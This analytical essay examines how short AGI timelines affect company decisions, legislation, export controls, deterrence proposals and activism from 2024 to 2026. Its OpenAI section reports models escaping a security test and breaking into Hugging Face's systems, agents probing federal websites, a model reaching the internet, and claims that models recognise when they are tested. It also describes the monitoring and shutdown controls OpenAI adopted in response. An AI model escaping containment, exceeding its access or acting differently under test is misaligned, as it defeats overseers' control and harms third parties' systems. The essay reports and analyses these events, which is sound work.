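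In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg defended publishing the weights of Meta's Llama models partly on commercial grounds, saying that Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system and didn't make its money by selling access to models. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, doubted that human-level AI was close. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. The shorter timeline came with more reluctance to publish weights, which is irreversible. But Meta was also spending heavily on a new research team, and may have become reluctant because it no longer wanted to give expensive work to competitors.

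The Chinese company DeepSeek is an exception to this pattern. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years, yet the company has continued to publish weights. Among leaders who expect AGI equally soon, one who thinks it will be dangerous has a reason to keep the weights private, while one who mostly fears that a few American companies will control it has a reason to publish them.

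### OpenAI's two pauses

The strongest evidence against a simple link between short timelines and recklessness comes from OpenAI, which twice stopped training some of its best models in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for the first pause. The company's models had escaped a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup, and there was early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be "Critical" on OpenAI's own scale of hacking ability.

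The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model improves through feedback on its attempts. OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that many jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and that safety research moved first. The new monitoring increased the computing cost of the work it covered by about 20%.

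When OpenAI paused training, it was keeping a promise. Its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic, which has much the same incentives, had given up a similar promise a few months earlier. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it.

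The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. Condon's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* instead reports that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. If OpenAI's dates are right, it stopped training five days before that disclosure.

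OpenAI then made it easier to stop again. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a job halts automatically if monitors find that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails. OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are not yet as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

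The incidents explain the pauses better than AGI forecasts do. An airline grounds its aircraft after a crash without needing a view on the future of aviation. Anthropic's leaders also have short timelines, but Axios reports that the company saw no need to pause because it thought its guardrails prevented the behavior that had worried OpenAI.

Still, if OpenAI's leaders had believed that a few weeks would decide who controlled the future, they would have found it very hard to pause at all. The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a rival that kept working at full speed would have lengthened its models' horizons by less than a fifth in that time. That figure probably overstates the progress OpenAI lost, because much of its other work continued.

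ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that pausing was a competitive disadvantage and that a company holding back alone can lose ground. They want every leading developer to show that its safeguards work before passing agreed limits, but they have not said what the first limit should be. Condon reports that the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, although in January Amodei had described stopping or substantially slowing the technology as untenable.

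The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggested that commercial pressure might soon end OpenAI's summer slowdown. The September pause partly answers that doubt, though OpenAI has not yet faced the harder test of stopping for months while a competitor catches up.

### The same company with a longer timeline

The table lists guesses about what a company with Anthropic's or OpenAI's products, rivals and revenue would have done if its leaders had expected progress to level off and AGI to arrive after 2050.

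| Step | Can the company undo it? | With AGI expected after 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a promise to halt | The wording, yes; the loss of trust, only slowly | Probably keep the promise, since the strictest rules would not apply for decades |
| Signing long computing contracts | Partly, where there is an exit clause or a buyer for the capacity | Sign many of them, but for less capacity and with more exits |
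| Publishing weights | No | Publish more readily |
| Pausing after an incident | Yes | Pause too, perhaps for longer |

If these guesses are right, short timelines had the most effect on the promise to stop. A company can easily promise to stop at a danger it expects in 2050, but the promise is harder to keep when the danger is a year away and a rival is equally close. Competition gives the company a reason to break the promise, and the short timeline makes that reason urgent. Short timelines would have had less effect on spending, since Amazon's leaders talk about AGI far less than Amodei does and Amazon is also spending vast sums on data centers.

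A weakness of the comparison is that these companies' revenue depends partly on their timelines. Investors funded them partly because they believed the founders' claims about AGI. A company that expected AGI after 2050 might never have raised enough money to face any of these choices.

### Is a careful company at the frontier better than none?

Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. A safety-focused company at the frontier can study the most capable models and show competitors that precautions are practical. In Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic adds that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

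GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and notes that the frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act together, but it admits that the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade them.

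Critics reply that the careful companies helped create the race they now cite as a reason to keep building AI. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, points out that Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that several other Anthropic founders also worked on them. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's wanted an alternative to OpenAI, but each new company also gave the others another competitor to worry about.

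The disagreement depends partly on how much a careful company speeds up the arrival of AGI. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without the company, and its safety work lowers this to 16%, but each year it brings AGI forward adds three percentage points because everyone has less time to prepare. If it brings AGI forward by one year, the risk is 19%, slightly lower than without the company, but at two years the risk rises to 22% and the world would be safer if the company didn't exist.

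A short timeline makes the company's defence look stronger. If AGI is two years away whatever one company does, that company can do its safety work without bringing AGI much closer. That assumption is least plausible for the leading company, whose own work largely determines the date. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it promises to delay if it has a significant lead and cannot show that the risk is contained, though OpenAI is so close behind that Anthropic may never have to delay.

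## What are governments doing about AI on short timelines?

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a company that stops alone will fall behind. A government can make every company in its territory stop at once, but governments have so far acted mostly against foreign rivals. The United States has tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' access to chips, and China has drafted limits on exports of AI technology. The most ambitious American bill to ban superintelligence has not left committee.

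| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | When it would end | Who could undo it | Hardest part to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on chips serving Chinese companies | In force since 19 November | When officials change it | Commerce Department or Congress | Customers who have switched to other suppliers |
| China's controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft | When officials revise the list | Chinese government | Lost foreign business |
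| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in committee | Pause: once a new agency has rules. Ban: never | Congress and the president | Destroyed models and dissolved companies |
| Ban on self-improving AI | Proposals | Once there are adequate safeguards | Congress and the president | A lead lost to foreign rivals |
| "National emergency" over AI | Speech | It has no legal effect | Nobody needs to | Sanders's credibility, if he is wrong |
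| State-led AGI project | Recommendation | No date set | Congress, by cutting funds | Any AGI it had built |
| Sabotage of a rival's AI project | Essay | Does not apply | Nobody, after an attack | Deaths and retaliation |

### A ban that could cover today's models

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Because AI only has to match human performance to qualify, the ban would cover most of what others call AGI.

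The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

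The most contentious part is a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. They include the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that having just one of these traits would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, the law would ban existing models, and applying it would not require a forecast. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems.

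Sanders and Casar give no date for AGI in their summary or in their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Instead, they argue mainly from recent cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' systems. They also quote the companies' promises to stop if their models became too dangerous, and complain that none had taken meaningful steps to keep them. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had announced two weeks earlier that it was pausing some of its training. Casar does mention how fast AI has already moved, saying that it went from the first ChatGPT to models nobody can properly control in just four years.

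The pause would be much easier to undo than the ban. It has no fixed end date, so a slow or underfunded department could prolong it for years, but the department could also end it by doing its job. To end the ban, Congress would have to pass a new law. Even then, the industry might need years to recover, because companies would have to retrain any models the department had destroyed, and staff of a dissolved company would have found other work.

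The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long doubted that AGI is close, takes a similar position. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he writes that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. Evidently, someone can favor a long pause without expecting AGI soon. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the bill's sponsors but wanted something more measured. Lawmakers in Britain have also proposed a ban on superintelligence, as Perrigo reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

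### Casar's "skinny bill"

In November Casar began calling for a narrower measure, posting "Ban RSI" on X. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. According to Reason, the post came the day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Casar then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the next Congress and might even win Republican votes. He wants the restriction to last until people have the situation under better control.

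This is the clearest sign in Congress that evidence of faster progress affects what politicians ask for, but it is not proof, because Casar had sponsored a much broader ban two months earlier. The METR estimate may have changed which part of that ban he thought most urgent, or he may have used it as a convenient occasion to promote a bill more likely to pass.

Representative Ro Khanna had already planned a similar measure in September. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes it as a ban on self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, that would last until federal safeguards exist. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also calls the ban temporary. Khanna's stated reason is the risk of extinction, which could justify the ban on almost any timeline. But the ban would seem pointless to a politician who didn't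 expect self-improving AI until 2060.

Enforcing the narrower ban would be difficult. Reason notes that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. Engineers at AI companies already have models write most of their code, so a strict definition would stop normal work, while a loose one might not stop anything. Congress could amend the definition later, but a company that had already built a much better model under a loose definition would still have it.

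### An emergency only the president can declare

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He warned about jobs, privacy, democracy and children's well-being, and about AI escaping human control and threatening humanity's existence. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also said these fears might be misplaced, but that he would "rather be safe than sorry". This argument from uncertainty works well for a short pause, which does little harm if the fears are wrong. It is weaker for a permanent ban, because someone who might be wrong has a reason to keep the ability to change course.

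The speech changed no law. Only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act, as Gioino explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026), and no vote followed the speech. A declaration by the president would allow the use of powers under many other laws, including power over some foreign transactions. It would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it, but presidents usually do. They renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the measure.

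Sanders's language has become more urgent during 2026. In February, according to the Congressional Record (2026), he told the Senate that the world was at the start of its most profound technological revolution. In August, Common Dreams reports, he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that AI capabilities had already reached "a critical threshold". He comes closest to a forecast in a Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, where he fears that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet "in the not-so-distant future", a phrase that could mean three years or thirty.

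In March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to slow AI down. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. In the bill, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cite warnings from AI researchers and company leaders. Congress could lift the moratorium at any time, but data centers take years to plan and build, so the shortage of computing power would outlast it. That delay is the bill's main benefit for someone who expects AGI within three years, but a major drawback for someone who doesn't.

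### Chips for China and models from China

The US rule of 19 November is already law. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting, in other countries, Nvidia chips that they could not import. Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect before the Commerce Department had considered public comments, and the department can revise or withdraw it without a vote in Congress. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the department withdrew another interim final rule, which had set up a worldwide system of chip licenses and which the Biden administration had announced four months earlier.

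A short timeline makes this kind of control look more valuable. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot would need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it lost this access entirely. Over two years, Moonshot would release about two major models instead of four. If AGI arrived at the end of those two years, the lost releases could decide who built it. Over twenty years they would matter much less, because Chinese manufacturers would have time to replace the missing chips, and the American rule would give them a guaranteed market.

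By contrast, a ban on exporting the machines that make chips matters less if AGI is close. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* mentions a bill to ban the export to China of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A factory needs years to turn a new machine into large numbers of working chips, so the ban would have little effect on a race that ended in 2028. Members of Congress who support the bill must expect a longer race or have other reasons.

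On 16 October, China proposed its own controls on AI exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Officials exempted technology already public and promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

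An export control is often more reversible than the export it stops. China's commerce ministry could remove a technology from its export control list next year, but it could not take back what a foreign company had already learned. An official who is unsure how important AI will be therefore has a reason to restrict exports now. The ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse, and it expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. Neither reason for restricting exports depends on AGI being near.

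Both governments also bargain with such controls. In late 2025 China suspended new restrictions on rare earths for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export bans to companies' subsidiaries. That December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Some officials argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but allowing them was an odd choice for a government that expected the race to be over within two or three years.

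### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Some Americans want the government to build AGI itself or pay companies to do it. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission set no date. A few months earlier, in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner had called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible and said he expected the government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028.

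Congress has moved much more cautiously. In July 2025 senators introduced a bill to create a Pentagon steering committee on AGI (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 2604*, 2025). That December Congress took AGI seriously enough to put a similar committee into the annual defense law, but the measure commits the country to almost nothing. The committee must study the path to AGI and will end on 31 December 2027.

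In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to join a Department of Energy testing program (LegisTrack, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Under the text on congress.wiki, the program would also propose options, "including potential nationalization", if superintelligence "seems likely to arise". This provision depends on a forecast, but the senators do not specify how likely or how soon superintelligence must be, so two officials with the same evidence could disagree about whether to prepare for nationalization.

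A state-led project would be easy to cancel in its first year. Later it might outlast the reasons for starting it, as the atomic bomb project did. If it succeeded, other countries would know that AGI was possible, even if Congress then stopped funding the project.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time, is now Meta's AI chief. They argued that China would notice such a project and not wait for it to succeed. If it did, the United States might dominate China, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Either prospect gives China a reason to sabotage the project, and the United States has the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one.

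*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff it calls "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government would begin with espionage. It could then secretly corrupt a rival's training runs, use malware to attack the power supply or cooling of its data centers and, as a last resort, bomb them. If each side knows that the other can do this, neither should bother to try for dominance. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that governments agree on what would provoke each response, build large data centers away from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that nobody is cheating.

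Whether a government's threat to attack a rival's AI project is believable depends on when the government expects superintelligence. Suppose it thinks the project has probability p of reaching superintelligence before the next good opportunity to stop it. The rival's success would do the government harm D, an attack would do it harm C, and the attack would work with probability s. Attacking is better than waiting only if p × s × D is greater than C. If the rival's success would be five times as harmful to the government as attacking, and attacks work half the time, p has to be above 40%. A government that expects superintelligence in twenty years would wait, and its rival would know that. One that thinks the rival is months away might attack, so the threat is believable only when time seems short, and by then a false alarm could start a war.

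How much warning governments get before AGI arrives may matter more than when it arrives. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about AI systems that do AI research without human help. If such systems sped up progress tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. A government that noticed after six months would already have missed what used to be five years of progress.

Critics doubt that governments would notice in time. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned whether a state could reliably disable a project spread over many sites, and warned that the threat of attack could encourage states to strike first. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to superintelligence, argued that the red lines are too vague and come too late, and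 that governments should act at earlier, clearer thresholds. Governments would then have more time, but they would also be threatening attacks over projects much less likely to be dangerous.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that nuclear deterrence also had vague red lines, and that a state need only make its rival doubt that a bid for dominance would succeed. They also pointed out that AI companies are poor at keeping secrets. Their reply is fair on detection but less convincing on escalation. During the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after an attack, and neither could easily mistake an attack for research. Under the sabotage proposal, a government attacks first because of what it thinks a rival is about to build, which is closer to the preventive war that Truman and Eisenhower rejected.

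Corrupted training runs can be repeated and data centers rebuilt, so covert sabotage might delay a rival by only months. Bombing would kill people and invite retaliation, and no later agreement could undo either. Inspections would be a less damaging way to find out what a rival is doing. Khanna called in September for a US–China agreement on basic inspections and safety standards, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

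### What would governments do if AGI were far off?

The United States would probably restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China even without a belief that AGI is near. It first banned them in October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and officials cited weapons and military planning. China had also restricted some AI exports before its leading companies talked much about AGI. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call, but he described it as one more race with China, and his chip policy has shifted back and forth with trade negotiations. Military and commercial rivalry explain most of these controls. Belief in a shorter timeline mainly affects how urgently officials close loopholes such as rented chips.

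Elections explain much of the timing on the other side. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (early 2026), Leicht predicted that Congress would have a brief chance to pass AI laws between the midterms and the start of presidential primary campaigns in late 2027. He based this on politicians' incentives, not on a date for AGI. Democrats won both chambers, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January. Trump will still be president, so a ban he opposes would need two-thirds of each chamber.

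Politicians also had good reason to think the subject would win votes. Giella reports that voters approved 46 of 47 local and state measures restricting data centers in the midterms. Sanders had urged candidates to "start talking about it now", as Wu reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026), and Curi describes a political strategy built around human survival in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (2026). Jobs are also a regular theme of the campaign. In August, Casar and 18 other members of Congress demanded hearings with AI executives, citing threats to both workers and security (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026).

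But electoral incentives do not fully explain what is in the bills. A politician who only wanted votes could attack data centers and job losses and ignore self-improving AI, since few voters have heard of it. Casar and Khanna made it a priority, most likely because they think it is close. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) also calls the threat from automated AI research "time-sensitive", but proposes a committee of both chambers. If forecasters moved their AGI predictions back to 2050, Sanders would probably still want a moratorium on data centers and Casar would still want hearings about jobs, but the bans on self-improving AI would lose most of their purpose.

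## How have safety advocates and departing staff acted?

Most people who fear AGI can sign letters, resign, go on hunger strike or block entrances, but they cannot pass a law or halt a training run. A very few have turned to threats or violence.

| Step | Who bears the cost | What they can undo | Illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letters, 2023 and 2026 | Hardly anyone | Signatories can change their minds | No |
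| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Coxon | He can find another job, but not recover his equity | No |
| Hunger strikes, 2025 | The strikers | Nearly everything, if they stop in time | No |
| Blocking or occupying offices, 2025–26 | Protesters and office staff | Most of it, apart from a criminal record | Usually |
| Firebomb at Sam Altman's home, 2026 | Altman and his family | The damage to a gate, though a death would have been permanent | Yes |

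### Letters and resignations

In 2023 hundreds of researchers, executives and investors signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It mentioned no date, so people could sign it whether they expected AGI in 2027 or 2070. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that at the end of July 2026 more than 1,000 tech employees signed a letter asking Washington to support a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI. Dario Amodei was among them, and because the letter asked for coordination, he could sign it without committing Anthropic to slow down alone.

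Some researchers have made the bigger sacrifice of resigning. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely about its dangers. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024, complaining that the company was putting new products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic within weeks.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster, risked far more when he left OpenAI that spring. The company wanted departing staff to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after journalists exposed it, and he kept his shares. At the time, he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2027 and that a catastrophe was more likely than not. His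 refusal was drastic, but it left him free to decide later whether to speak out, whereas signing would have committed him to silence.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. He thought both companies were irresponsible because they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and putting everyone's life at risk. He added that people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

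*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not accuse either of faking it. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not make this decision alone, and wanted governments to intervene or the companies to slow down together.

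In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop* the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought that colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped them justify pushing ahead. He said models were getting harder to monitor as they improved and now routinely recognized when someone was testing them.

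Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone at ">10% within the next decade". He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He called the risk from current models low.

Coxon described what AI's builders think could happen by about 2030, without giving a probability, while Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, only about four percentage points fall before the end of 2030. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) summarized Hubinger's estimate as over 10% "this decade", which more than doubles the yearly risk. Neither man gave a date for AGI in these statements, although Coxon's warning makes sense only if something close to superintelligence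 could arrive within about four years.

The posts had 115 million views by the following evening and 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation, according to paddo. Views count how often X displayed a post, not how many people agreed with it. But some of Coxon's former colleagues called his account "broadly accurate". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and he also published a plan to keep building. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Within a week, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for AI development to slow down. Some of this was already under way, since Amodei had signed the July letter and OpenAI had paused some of its training in August.

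Coxon left Anthropic after four months, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Employees there have to stay for six months before they receive any equity, and he told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. That stake may give him an interest in damaging Anthropic, but a weak one, because he criticized both companies in the same post.

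A short timeline does not explain why he left in September instead of waiting until November. Someone who fears a catastrophe by the end of 2030 still has more than fifty months, and by staying for two of them he would have earned money he could have spent on preventing it. But he would also have been helping to build models he considered dangerous, and waiting for the money might have made him less credible. As far as press reports show, he published opinions but no confidential documents. His resignation cost him money and was hard to reverse, but it broke no law and, unlike a leak, could not help a rival.

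### Hunger strikes and blocked doors

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, and Denys Sheremet soon joined him. Trazzi asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that DeepMind would stop releasing more powerful models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. The request was modest and close to what Amodei and Altman called for a year later, but DeepMind did not grant it. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week for medical reasons, while Reichstadter continued for several weeks.

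A hunger strike is drastic, but strikers can end it at any time before it does lasting damage, and they mainly harm themselves. The tactic also suits people who think time is short, because strikers need an answer within weeks. But Reichstadter's willingness to take personal risks for a cause clearly did not begin with a forecast about AGI. Before he campaigned against AI, he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington, D.C., during protests over abortion rights in 2022, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

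Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024 after falling out with PauseAI, an international movement that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. PauseAI counts property damage as violence and forbids its volunteers from trespassing or blocking entrances. Both groups thought AI might kill everyone, so that belief alone doesn't explain why only Stop AI chose civil disobedience.

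Members of Stop AI blocked the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, and police arrested several of them. In November 2025 a member of their defense team served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theater. A month later Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. He had given up some of his own freedom, but OpenAI could have reversed anything he had done to it within a day.

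Students used similar tactics in August 2026, when they occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed 13 of them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). People have also occupied offices over wars, rents and tuition fees, so the occupation is weak evidence of when these students expected AGI.

### A threat and a firebomb

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. According to Goldman, Kirchner had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another Stop AI leader, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI alerted the security staff of AI companies. In a public statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the group warned that Kirchner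 might be a danger to himself or others but said it knew of no specific threat. He had disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Nobody has his own account of what he intended or why.

According to court records, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026, setting a gate alight but hurting nobody. Police then arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Villalobos (2026), describes a document Moreno-Gama was carrying, in which he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. He also wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". One part was about "our impending extinction" and the danger of AI.

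Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), prosecutors would treat the case as domestic terrorism if they found that he had meant to change public policy. California prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty in May and is presumed innocent.

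The complaint gives the motive he allegedly stated, but the passages it quotes give no date for AGI. The word "impending" suggests he thought extinction was near, and so does a message he posted on PauseAI's public chat server in December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." But someone could write that because they expected AGI in two years, or because they thought companies and governments had stopped listening.

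His lawyer offered a different explanation in July, saying that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reports her complaint that prosecutors had turned a vandalism case into attempted murder. Her account is compatible with the alleged motive, since an illness can weaken someone's judgment while the ideas around them influence whom they blame. Nobody outside the case can say how much each contributed.

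### How the movement responded

The main organizations immediately condemned the attack. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

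PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) acknowledges that the suspect had been on the group's chat server for about two years. He had posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, and moderators had warned him about one they considered ambiguous. He held no role in the group and attended no events. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but stopped when colleagues realized investigators might need them. In a later essay, *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI called such attacks contrary to its aims and, "more to the point", morally wrong. The moral objection matters because a group that objected only on tactical grounds might change its mind if it thought violence would work.

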